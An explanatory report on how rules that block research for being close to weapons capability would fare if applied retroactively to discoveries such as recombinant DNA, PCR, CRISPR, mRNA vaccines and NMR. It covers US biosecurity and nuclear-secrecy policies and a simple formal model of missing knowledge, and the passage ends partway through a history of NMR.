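# Retrospective tests of hazard-proximity rules on landmark scientific discoveries

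## What a hazard-proximity rule is and what a retrospective test asks

A hazard-proximity rule blocks research or publication because the result would bring knowledge within a set distance of a weapons capability. That distance is the rule's threshold. The phrase is not a legal term, but rules that fit it exist in nuclear physics, in the study of dangerous pathogens and, more recently, in the filters that AI companies put on their models. Such a rule can block a safe experiment by a researcher who intends no harm, if somebody else could take the finding and be most of the way to a weapon.

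Critics of hazard-proximity rules often argue from history that a rule, had it been in force at the time, would have stopped a discovery that nobody would now want to give up. A retrospective test is a disciplined version of that argument. The tester applies the rule to a past piece of research, using only what people knew then, and works out what it would have blocked. Testers usually choose landmark discoveries because almost nobody now disputes their large benefits.

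### Five landmark discoveries

In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), certain atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field respond to radio waves of a matching frequency. Chemists use NMR to work out the structure of molecules, and hospitals use it in magnetic resonance imaging to see inside the body.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. *The Biorisk Question*, an essay from the biotechnology company Asimov, traces it to June 1972, when Stanford graduate student Janet Mertz found an enzyme that made the joining easy. Drug makers use it to make human insulin and many other medicines in bacteria and other cells.

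The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA, roughly doubling the number of copies with each round of heating and cooling. Laboratories use it to detect infections, identify people from traces at a crime scene and prepare DNA for further study.

CRISPR is a repetitive pattern in bacterial DNA that forms part of a defence against viruses. Yoshizumi Ishino came across it in 1987. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier later helped turn it into a gene-editing technique (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Researchers use the technique to change genes in crops and laboratory animals, and doctors have begun to use it to treat inherited blood disorders.

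An mRNA vaccine delivers messenger RNA, a short-lived set of genetic instructions. The body's cells use these instructions to make a harmless piece of a virus, which prepares the immune system to respond to the real virus later. Two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines work this way, and companies are trying the method on other infections and cancer.

### Doing, funding and publishing

A rule can forbid scientists from doing the research, funders from paying for it, or anyone from publishing it. People who claim that a rule "would have stopped" a discovery rarely specify which, though the consequences are very different.

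The most drastic restriction is a ban on the work itself. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a study of the misuse of language technology, summarises Marchant and Pope's 2009 case against such bans. Marchant and Pope argued that bans are hard to enforce across borders, that legal language is too blunt for a fast-moving field, that statutes become outdated, and that interested parties can use them for their own narrow ends. They also argued that nobody can predict which advances will have harmful uses, which is the only one of these objections that a retrospective test can examine directly.

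Withholding funding is a milder measure. In 2014 the US government paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and lifted the pause in 2017. The pause did not apply to laboratories with private or foreign funding.

Control of publication comes even later, after the result exists. The standard case is the work of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States on how bird flu might spread between mammals. After a dispute over whether to publish the details, the US advisory board on biosecurity reversed itself in March 2012 and recommended full publication, according to *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) recounts that the Dutch government objected to the release of Fouchier's paper and required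 him to apply for an export licence, which it later granted. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the publication restrictions lasted a few months. Nobody had to repeat or abandon an experiment because of the licence, so the episode is weak evidence about what science would have lost if the research had been banned.

### Misuse and accidents

Biosecurity protects against deliberate misuse of biology, while biosafety protects against accidents, such as an infected laboratory worker or an escaped organism. The two overlap in practice, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* groups the "safe and secure handling" of pathogens under a single objective. A retrospective test has to distinguish them. Biosafety rules cover organisms and materials, and a laboratory can often comply by improving containment and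 then continue its work. A hazard-proximity rule belongs to biosecurity because it covers knowledge, and containment does not restrict a finding that anyone can read.

Past rules often dealt with only one of the two. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Threats*, writes that before the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, officials saw biological threats mainly as a matter of laboratory safety or state weapons programmes. They added terrorist use only afterwards. Later accounts tend to blur this distinction. Asimov describes the guidelines from the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as "biosecurity" guidelines, but the lasting effects it mentions, weakened strains of bacteria and separate waste bins, are precautions against accidents. Accidents were not the only fear at the time. Paul Berg, in whose laboratory Mertz worked, later recalled colleagues saying that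 one could now "make some dangerous things". Still, a test that treats Asilomar as a hazard-proximity rule is partly a test of precautions against accidents.

### The test in five steps

The steps in a retrospective test are to specify the rule, establish what was known when, judge each result under the rule, estimate what would have happened if a result had been blocked, and score the rule.

Popular versions of the argument tend to fail from the start because they don't specify the rule. In May 2003 the online magazine *spiked* held a conference in London with the Royal Institution and other partners. Guldberg (2003), in *Panic Attack*, describes its message as a challenge to "unfounded scares" and lists a mobile phone operators' association and a public relations firm among the sponsors. Before the conference, 40 scientists answered a survey on what the world would lack if the precautionary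 principle had prevailed in the past. The principle is roughly that society should guard against a serious harm before anyone has proved it. The cycling trade magazine BikeBiz describes the version at issue as one that allows experiments only with a guarantee of no harmful outcome. Almost nothing could meet that requirement, as the survey answers show. Ilya Eigenbrot of Imperial College London wrote that the world would lack practically all drugs, all flight, nuclear power and the bicycle.

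The science writer Colin Tudge (2022) objected that the scientists had tested a caricature of the principle. In *Assessing the Risk*, a reply written the week after the conference and later reposted on a blog, he argued that sensible people understand the principle to include weighing risks against benefits, and that everything on the list would have passed that version. Penicillin, for example, arrived when any wound could turn gangrenous, so the risks people could perceive were clearly worth taking.

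So the same inventions fail under one wording and pass under the other. Stirling (2016) complains that attacks on precaution often pay little attention to the form it takes in a given setting, and the survey is a good example. Strict wordings did have some basis, though. Guldberg (2004), in *Taking the debate to Europe*, cites one that the philosophers Søren Holm and John Harris had set out in *Nature* in order to criticise it. It calls for preventive measures even where the harm is unlikely and the causal link is weak. Tudge's reply assumes that people could see the benefits in advance, which is fair for penicillin but much less so for quantum mechanics, which was also on the list.

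A hazard-proximity rule is narrower than either version because only closeness to a weapon triggers it, not risk in general, so it would not block the bicycle. Tudge's defence applies to such a rule only if the rule's text includes a clause for weighing benefits, so the tester needs the actual text and its date. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, studied a US policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), the official category for life-science research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The government introduced the policy in 2024 and quickly rescinded it.

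To date the knowledge, a tester writes down what a reviewer could have known on the day and leaves out the discovery's later success. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes this difficult. Both technical facts and worries need to be dated. Asimov notes that hazards from mixing the genes of different organisms seemed remote until Mertz's enzyme, because the mixing itself was so difficult. If Harris is right about 2001, a tester who imagines a reviewer in 1973 worrying about terrorists using recombinant DNA is probably attributing a later fear to that reviewer.

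The rule then has to be applied to each result separately. CRISPR, for instance, covers several results. Ishino's 1987 paper reported an odd pattern in bacterial DNA, whose importance he did not appreciate, and a verdict on that paper doesn't establish whether the later editing tool would pass. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the rule is per-step, applied to each new result by itself, or cumulative, applied to the result together with everything already known. A long series of small advances can pass a per-step rule every time and still end very close to a weapon.

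Asimov's criterion shows how much the choice of question matters. It asks whether a technology, if it worked, would overcome the protections that currently keep people safe. The company applies it to its own scientists' work on microbes that make an industrial chemical used in medicines, textiles and an explosive. Judged only by its closeness to a hazard, the work looks bad. The scientists and a panel of outside consultants concluded that it removed no protection, because the chemical was already cheap and openly sold and the real obstacles came later in the process. The company has an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own research, but the reasoning is easy to check.

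If the test finds that the rule would have blocked a discovery, the tester still has to estimate what would have happened next. Another laboratory might have made the discovery a year later, a country without the rule might have made it first, or the whole field might have moved in another direction. The usual measure is the counterfactual delay, the time between the actual date of the discovery and the date when somebody would have made it had the rule blocked the original work. Historical evidence seldom shows how long that delay would have been. The harm done by a precaution is rarely visible, but it was in the case of the 1980s advice to lay babies on their side or front. Guldberg reports a talk in which the pathologist Colin Berry said that Britain had been losing some 1,300 to 1,400 babies a year to sudden infant death, and that the toll fell to between 300 and 400 once doctors reversed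 the advice. Testers can't make that kind of before-and-after comparison for a discovery that never happened.

Scoring a rule means counting two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless or beneficial research that the rule blocks. If the scientists' assessment was right, blocking the work on the chemical-making microbes would have been a false positive, because it would have protected nobody and deprived the world of a cleaner way of making the chemical. A false negative is dangerous research that the rule lets through. For example, a screen that compares orders for synthetic DNA with a list of known pathogens produces a false negative when it passes a harmful design that resembles nothing on the list. A test that uses only landmark discoveries can find false positives but not false negatives, because its sample leaves out the dangerous research.

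The closest published study to such a scoring exercise covers health and environmental regulation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the suspected risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

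Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false positives is misplaced. Their result is a reason to doubt long lists of supposed victims of regulation, including the list from 2003, but it applies poorly to bans on research. Scientists can keep studying a sweetener after a regulator restricts it, and can eventually show that it is safe, whereas a ban on an experiment may prevent them from gathering the evidence that would show the ban was a mistake. Under Hansen and Tickner's standard, such a ban would never count as a false positive.

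### Why the question has returned

AI systems now do a growing share of research, and people are proposing limits on what those systems and their users may pursue. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call an agent an "AI scientist" if it generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out whole research projects with minimal human supervision. They propose that when such an agent orders a biological sequence from an automated laboratory, an independent AI overseer should predict what the product would do. If the predicted risk is above a set threshold, the order should be halted and human reviewers called in. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence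 Research Institute. They want states to outlaw research that advances toward AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, though they concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Both proposals would restrict work because it is close to a dangerous capability, although superintelligence is not a weapon in the ordinary sense.

No published study seems to have tested a single hazard-proximity rule on all of NMR, recombinant DNA, PCR, CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. Searches of the web and preprints found none, but they did not cover medical databases, where one could exist. Historians and policy scholars have written about several of these discoveries individually, and their judgements are attributed by name below. Unattributed verdicts are this report's own interpretation of a rule's published criteria, and a reader who interprets the criteria differently could reasonably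 reach a different verdict.

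## How rules measure closeness to a weapon

US regulators have judged how close research is to a weapon by the organism a scientist handles, the change an experiment would make to that organism, and the subject the knowledge belongs to. Economists have measured the distance between a paper and a practical use by the number of citations between them, though no regulator seems to have adopted this measure. An experiment can be close to a weapon by one measure and far from it by another, so the choice of measure can decide a verdict before anyone considers the historical evidence.

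### Lists of agents

The US select agent rules are the easiest to apply. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture keep a list of several dozen pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. For the agents that affect people, the law requires officials to consider how badly exposure would harm someone, how the agent spreads, and how well drugs and vaccines work against it. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register and pass a federal background check, and the government reviews certain experiments in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found no overarching federal law on the subject with enforceable penalties beyond this programme.

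To apply the select agent rules to a past experiment, a tester only needs to know which organisms and toxins the scientists had in the laboratory and whether any of them is on the list, so two testers will nearly always agree. But the list covers materials rather than knowledge, which is what a hazard-proximity rule is about. A scientist who learns how a listed pathogen resists treatment by studying a harmless relative handles nothing on the list and can publish freely, while a colleague developing a vaccine against the listed pathogen has to register. The select agent rules are part of the argument mainly because research on listed agents became more expensive after Congress tightened the rules in 2002.

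Congress ordered the first list in 1996, so anyone who applies the rules to work from the 1970s must either use a modern list, which reflects later fears, or guess what officials would have listed at the time.

Lists miss whatever nobody has thought to put on them, so the US government has changed how companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that from 13 October 2026, suppliers must catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. Checking resemblance means comparing two strings of letters, while assessing function often takes a biologist's judgement. Regulators face the same trade-off when they move from listing organisms to describing experiments.

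### Kinds of experimental outcome

In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. It named seven "experiments of concern". An experiment belongs on the list if it would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
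- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change the range of hosts that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help somebody turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

Only the last item is about weapons themselves. The others are properties that a weapon-maker might want but that vaccine developers and epidemiologists have their own reasons to study. The committee wanted informed scientists to discuss such experiments before anyone did them, or at least before anyone published them in full detail, but it did not propose to ban them. A retrospective test that counts every experiment on the list as a lost discovery therefore applies a stricter rule than the Fink committee proposed.

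To apply the list, a reviewer has to predict an experiment's result. This is easy when the scientists state their aim, as Fouchier and Kawaoka did with bird flu, and much harder when the result is a surprise. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile with an altered mousepox virus reported that it killed the animals, including some they had vaccinated. A reviewer who read only the plan might well have approved it, but a tester who already knows the result will find that hard to do.

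Later US policies combined lists of agents with types of research outcome. A 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern covered 15 agents and toxins and seven types of outcome. The 2024 policy covered many more agents and divided the research into two categories.

Category 1 succeeded the older policy on dual-use research. A project belonged in it only if it met three conditions. First, it involved an agent within the policy's scope, which included all select agents and other pathogens that require high containment. Second, reviewers could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, which largely restated the Fink report's list and added others, such as making a toxin more potent. Third, the resulting knowledge, product or technology could be misused, with no more than minor modification, to pose a significant threat.

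Category 2 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic and pathogens that an experiment might make capable of causing one. It applied when researchers could expect their work to make such a pathogen more transmissible or virulent in people, or better at evading human immunity. It also applied when they planned to recreate or work with an extinct or already enhanced one. Both the scientists' institution and the federal department funding the work had to review these projects.

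The Congressional Research Service expected the 2024 policy to classify more research as dual-use research of concern than its predecessors had. The condition about minor modification would have limited that growth. This condition is also the closest any of these policies comes to an explicit threshold, because it concerns how much work would remain for someone who wanted to do harm.

### US policy since May 2025

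The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. Gain-of-function research alters an infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, often because scientists want to anticipate how the agent might evolve.

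Those 120 days ran out in early September 2025. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It also replaces the policies of 2012 and 2014 and related guidance from 2017, but leaves the select agent rules and export controls unchanged.

The new policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere in the world. Research meets the definition if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are greater harm from the agent, disrupted immunity or vaccination, resistance to treatment or evasion of detection, greater stability or spread, a changed host range, a more susceptible host population, and the recreation of an eradicated or extinct agent.

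In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson points out that most of these were already in the Fink report. He welcomes the ban and in effect applies it retrospectively, counting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's among the work it forbids.

The bigger change is that the policy no longer uses a list of agents. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy can cover work on any biological agent that could produce the listed outcomes and serious consequences. The definition of an agent includes any microorganism, or part of one, that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or spoil food or equipment, so a laboratory studying a mould that attacks wheat has to ask the same questions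 as one studying influenza.

To apply the policy, a tester first checks that the experiment involves a biological agent, then estimates how likely experts of the time would have considered each of the seven outcomes. If they would have called an outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the experiment falls outside the policy. If they would have given it a "non-trivial likelihood", the experiment is potential gain-of-function research, and a federal agency may fund it only after an independent review body concludes that it is not the dangerous kind. If the risk was substantial, or the scientists were aiming for the outcome, the ban applies. At each stage the tester must also judge whether serious harm to society could follow.

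The policy puts no numbers on "non-trivial" or "substantial", so two careful testers could easily put the same past experiment on different sides of the line between banned and potential research. Mondaq calls that line critical and advises institutions to prepare defensible ways of drawing it. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, describes the policy as "a single, clear standard". But according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest, even some scientists who favour tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would make the rules harder to follow. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news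 service, the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broadly defined categories would impede the response to future outbreaks.

Tudge defends precaution on the grounds that sensible people weigh risks against benefits, but this text only partly supports that defence. A footnote to the definition calls for weighing the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines against a biological attack. Scientists must also submit a risk-benefit assessment for potential gain-of-function research. But they can't use the assessment to win approval for research that meets the definition of dangerous, and the footnote doesn't mention benefits outside medicine.

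In mid-November 2026 the policy was in force but only partly in operation. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from NIH, the main US funder of medical research, gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. The policy gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another. Projects NIH had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed those requirements as pending. A claim that "current US rules" would have stopped a discovery should therefore refer to the July 2026 text, and criticism of the 2024 policy may not apply to it.

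### Subject matter

US nuclear law restricts information by topic. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", plus all data on producing fissionable material (material that can release energy by nuclear fission) or using it to generate power. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body created by the Act, could remove data from the category if it decided that publication would not harm the country's defence and security. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 and adjusted the definition's wording, but kept the three topics.

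Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, which lawyers call "born secret", and stays secret until the government releases it. Most other official secrets become secret only when somebody marks a document as classified. The definition of Restricted Data has no exception for scientists who work privately without government money, so on its face it covers them too.

A tester has to ask whether the result concerned one of the three subjects and whether the Commission had released that kind of data by the date in question. The release decisions matter as much as the definition because "concerning" can be read narrowly or broadly. One reader might treat a measurement of how a common metal behaves under neutron bombardment as ordinary physics, while another might say it concerns the production of fissionable material. The definition also deliberately covers a peaceful technology, power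 generation, and relies on officials to release the harmless parts later.

The outcome-based policies leave research free unless a reviewer finds a problem, whereas Restricted Data is secret until it is declassified. The definition also doesn't depend on how close a weapon is to completion, so an early, trivial fact about bomb manufacture is treated the same as the final missing detail. Sorting by topic takes little effort, and the risk tiers that some AI companies use to filter biology questions appeal for a similar reason.

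### Distance in a network of citations

None of these rules yields a number. *The Dual Frontier*, a 2017 paper in *Science* by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, measures the distance from scientific papers to patented inventions in citation steps, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away. If no patent cites a paper but a one-step paper does, it is two steps away, and so on along the shortest chain.

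Of the papers cited at least once, 80 per cent were linked by a chain of citations to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents were linked back to a paper. Linked papers were typically two to four citations from a patent, as were linked patents from a paper.

An official could turn this measure into a hazard-proximity rule by replacing the patents with a set of documents that mark a weapons capability, then blocking any paper within a chosen number of steps of those documents. The measure is objective, and a computer could apply it to the whole scientific literature, but it has at least three serious faults as a rule.

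The most serious problem with citation distance is that it can't be measured on the day a paper is published, because a chain from a patent to a paper exists only once later authors have cited the paper. A tester can compute the distance of a 1970s paper today, but only from citations that no reviewer in the 1970s could have seen, so the measurement relies on hindsight. An official could instead trace a new paper's own references, but that would show whether the paper draws on weapons research, not whether weapons research could draw on it.

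The network is also densely connected. If most cited papers are within a few steps of some patent, a generous threshold could catch a large share of science. There would be far fewer weapons documents than patents, so the distances would be longer, but Ahmadpoor and Jones's figures don't give the size of the difference.

Finally, a chain of citations does not show which papers were necessary for an invention. A paper one step from a patent might supply the central idea, or it might be one of fifty background references. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers cited directly by patents, and the patents citing them, tended to have more influence within their own domains. If the same is true near weapons, which it may not be, a rule based on closeness would block unusually important papers, and counting the blocked papers would understate the loss.

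### Counting the missing pieces

A more direct measure starts from what somebody would need to know. Suppose that a weapons capability requires certain pieces of knowledge, and call any set of pieces that is sufficient a route. There may be more than one route. Write R for a route and K for the set of everything publicly known on a given day. The distance from public knowledge to the capability is the number of pieces still missing on the shortest route:

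d(K) = min |R \ K|, taken over all routes R

Here R \ K means the pieces in R that are not in K, and the bars count them. A distance of zero means public knowledge is already sufficient. Each publication either lowers the distance or leaves it unchanged. No regulation uses this formula, but it makes vague phrases like "minor modification" explicit.

Now let X be the set of pieces that a new result would reveal, and let t be the threshold. A per-step rule judges the result by itself:

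block X if d(X) ≤ t

A cumulative rule adds the result to what people already know:

block X if d(K ∪ X) ≤ t and d(K ∪ X) < d(K)

The symbol ∪ joins the two sets. The second condition in the cumulative rule requires the result to shorten the distance. Without it, the rule would block every new paper once public knowledge came within the threshold, even papers unrelated to weapons.

The 2024 policy was cumulative in this sense. It defined dual-use research of concern by what reviewers could anticipate based on current understanding, and whether a harmful use needs only minor modification depends on what else people know. The 2026 policy is closer to a per-step rule, since its seven outcomes describe what one project does to one agent. It isn't purely per-step, because scientists must halt an approved project if the research "or context changes" in a way that raises the risk, so someone else's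 discovery can stop it.

Restricted Data fits neither formula. Any piece on a covered subject is secret whatever the value of d.

### An example with six pieces

For example, a capability might have a single route of six pieces, A to F. If the public knows A, B and C, three are missing. With a threshold of one, the cumulative rule blocks any result that would leave one piece or none missing.

| Next result | Missing before | Missing after | Per-step rule | Cumulative rule |
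|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth piece | 3 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Fifth piece | 2 | 1 | passes | blocks |
| Sixth piece, if the fifth gets out anyway | 1 | 0 | passes | blocks |

Suppose D is the fourth piece published. It leaves two missing, so the rule allows it. Publishing either E or F would then leave only one missing, so the rule blocks both. If a laboratory in another country publishes E anyway, F would complete the set, so the rule still blocks F.

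The per-step rule passes everything, because each piece on its own leaves five missing. It would stop only a paper that revealed five or more pieces at once, and the authors could avoid that by splitting the paper in two. The argument for a cumulative rule is that, if everybody obeys it, two pieces stay out of public knowledge indefinitely, while under the per-step rule the whole recipe becomes public.

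The drawback of this protection is that the cumulative rule's verdicts depend on the order of discovery. Suppose D is a general laboratory method that thousands of biologists would use every day, and E and F are narrow findings of little interest to anyone but a weapon-maker. If D comes first, the rule allows it and blocks E and F, which is about the best result a rule can achieve. If E comes first, the rule allows E and blocks D, even though D has the same benefits and contributes just as much to the weapon in both cases.

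If the three missing pieces are equally likely to arrive in any order, D has a one-in-three chance of coming first and so passing. If the rule had been in force when none of the six was known, the first four to arrive would have passed, and D's chance would have been two in three. In general, with m pieces missing and m larger than t, m − t − 1 of them pass, so a given piece passes with probability (m − t − 1)/m. General tools usually pass if they arrive early in a field's history, but not if they arrive late.

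When a critic and a defender of a cumulative rule disagree about whether it would have stopped some tool, they may differ only over how much the public knew at the time.

An exemption for useful tools would remove the margin that the rule was meant to protect, because letting D through after E leaves only F missing. Officials could keep the margin by blocking E earlier to leave room for D, but they would have to know that D was coming, and what it would be good for, before anyone had discovered it.

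### What the count leaves out

The formula treats all pieces as equally hard to find, which they never are, so it can permit a more dangerous situation than one it blocks. Suppose a competent team would need ten months to work out D for itself but only one month each for E and F. If D comes out first, the rule allows it because two pieces are still missing, even though the team could find both in two months. If E comes out first, the rule then blocks F because only D would be missing, even though D would take the team ten months.

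The fix is to weight each missing piece, for example by the months of work it would take, and add up the weights. Asimov's scientists reasoned roughly this way when they judged that their chemical-making microbes left the hard part of the task still to be done. The weights are hard to estimate in advance, though, and nobody can know how long an undiscovered piece would take to find.

Some of what a weapon-maker needs is not in any publication. Tacit skill is know-how that people learn by practice and can't fully write down, such as how to keep a fragile cell culture alive. In a 1995 paper, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on such skill, and that the ability could partly disappear if a generation of designers stopped practising. If they are right, d(K) can reach zero while most people still lack the capability, and a rule that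 counts only published pieces will block too early.

How much weight tacit skill deserves is unsettled. Homeland Security Newswire summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models. The models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that the novices lacked more than tacit skill. Written knowledge also adds distance when it is wrong or when a beginner can't tell whether it is right. Distance therefore depends on who is seeking the capability. A state laboratory with experienced staff may be two pieces away from a capability that is twenty pieces away for an amateur, so a rule has to specify which of them it is meant to stop.

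The count is harder when there are several routes to the weapon. In the example, suppose a second route needs only A, B, G and H. Then the distance is two from the start, not three, and the rule should block D, E and F less readily than G and H. It should let D through, because D shortens only the longer route. Officials who haven't noticed the second route will get both the distance and these decisions wrong. Historians have the opposite problem, because they know routes that people found decades later and may treat them as if a reviewer could have seen them.

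Taking the minimum also hides progress on every route except the shortest. If a difficult route is one piece from completion, researchers can fill in an easier one until it is also one piece short without lowering d. The rule will allow all of this work, even though it creates a second, easier way to finish.

General tools pose a different problem because they contribute to many capabilities. Suppose officials watch ten capabilities that all depend on one tool, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being far enough along for the tool to trigger the rule. The chance that at least one is that far along is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The longer the watch list, the more likely a widely useful tool is to trigger the rule. Yet if all ten capabilities are still far off, the tool doesn't trigger it, even though it brings each of them a little closer. A rule that added up the progress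 across all ten would count these contributions, but it would be even stricter on general tools and would need to weigh that progress against their many peaceful uses.

The 2026 policy mostly avoids the issue by requiring a biological agent. It does not cover a method that works on any DNA until somebody uses the method on an agent and one of the seven outcomes is in prospect. Nor does it cover purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. If scientists then propose to make such an agent in the laboratory, the policy applies to that step. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor how AI and biology are converging.

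## Nuclear magnetic resonance and secrecy in nuclear physics

NMR and the atomic bomb both grew out of the nuclear physics of the 1930s, and some physicists worked on both. Felix Bloch, who shared a Nobel Prize for NMR, did research in 1942 and 1943 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, according to a chronology in the Online Archive of California. It is plausible that a ban on all nuclear physics would have prevented the development of MRI scanners, but not that a ban on only the results useful for a bomb would have done so.

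### From molecular beams to medical scanners

Many atomic nuclei behave like tiny spinning magnets. Physicists call the strength of such a magnet its magnetic moment. In a steady magnetic field the nucleus wobbles like a tilted top, and a radio wave that matches the rate of the wobble can flip it over. Edward Purcell of Harvard, who shared the prize with Bloch, gave the condition for a match in his Nobel lecture, *Research in nuclear magnetism* (1952). In modern notation it is:

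hf = μH₀ / I

Here f is the frequency, μ the magnetic moment, H₀ the strength of the field, I the spin of the nucleus (one half for hydrogen) and h Planck's constant. For hydrogen in a field of one tesla, f is about 42.6 million cycles a second, an ordinary radio frequency.

The main uses of NMR come from this equation. Physicists use it to calculate μ from the field and the frequency, and engineers use known values of μ to measure fields. Chemists look for tiny differences in frequency, which arise because the electrons around a nucleus slightly alter the field there. In an MRI scanner, the field varies across the body, so the frequency of a signal shows where it came from.

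Isidor Rabi of Columbia University published the theory in 1937 with none of these uses in mind. According to *Early Magnetic Resonance Experiments* (Ramsey, 1993), he only wanted to find the signs of nuclear moments, and at first he didn't notice that his formula implied a sharp resonance. That September Cornelis Gorter visited from the Netherlands, where he had tried and failed to detect resonance in solids. While they talked, Rabi realised that an electronic oscillator would expose every molecule to the same frequency and make the resonance much sharper.

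Rabi's group sent a beam of molecules through two magnets that bent it in opposite directions, so a molecule normally returned to its course and hit a detector. Between the magnets they applied an oscillating field. When its frequency matched that of the nuclei's wobble, nuclei flipped, the second magnet no longer cancelled the effect of the first, and the signal dropped. The group published the result in 1938. Their oscillator used a standard circuit from the *Radio Amateur's Handbook*.

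Physicists could now measure nuclear moments accurately. With hydrogen gas, Rabi's group expected one peak but found six, because of interactions inside the molecule. This was an early sign that resonance could reveal a nucleus's surroundings. In 1940 Luis Alvarez and Bloch published a similar measurement on a beam of neutrons. Alvarez later told Ramsey that Bloch had thought of the method before seeing Rabi's papers.

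All these experiments needed a beam, but chemists and doctors needed resonance in ordinary solids and liquids, which was not achieved until the end of 1945. Yevgeni Zavoisky tried at Kazan in the Soviet Union in 1941 and failed, according to Spectroscopy World's *Spectroscopy Since 1975*, and Gorter reported another failure in 1942. King's College London's *The History of NMR* attributes Gorter's first failure to insensitive equipment. Ramsey calls it a puzzle, because Nicolaas Bloembergen got satisfactory results with the same sample many years later.

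Purcell, Henry Torrey and Robert Pound found nuclear magnetic resonance in paraffin wax at Harvard on 15 December 1945. *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance* (Horowitz, 2019) describes how they nearly missed it. They thought the nuclei might need hours to settle in the field, so Purcell agreed to turn the magnet on at about seven in the morning. The settling took only a ten-thousandth of a second. They spent the day varying the magnet current around the value they had calculated, and saw nothing. Late in the day Pound suggested turning the current all the way up, and the signal appeared as they brought it back down, at 80 amperes instead of the expected 73.

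Within a month Bloch, William Hansen and Martin Packard detected resonance at Stanford without knowing of the Harvard work. Bloch pointed out in a theoretical paper accompanying *The Nuclear Induction Experiment* (Bloch, Hansen and Packard, 1946) that the new effects needed only "very modest equipment", which meant many other researchers could enter the field.

Chemists took up the method as its resolution improved. Imaging followed in 1973, when the chemist Paul Lauterbur published pictures made by varying the magnetic field across a sample. Horowitz estimates that there have been more than a billion medical scans since then. Purcell admitted in 1988 that he had not foreseen these uses.

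### The debt to radar

Purcell, Torrey and Pound all worked at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, the wartime American radar project, and were finishing up there when Purcell asked over lunch whether one could find Rabi's resonance in a solid. Much of their apparatus was leftover radar gear. They chose paraffin as their sample because it is full of hydrogen and, as they knew from their microwave research, absorbs very little radiation itself.

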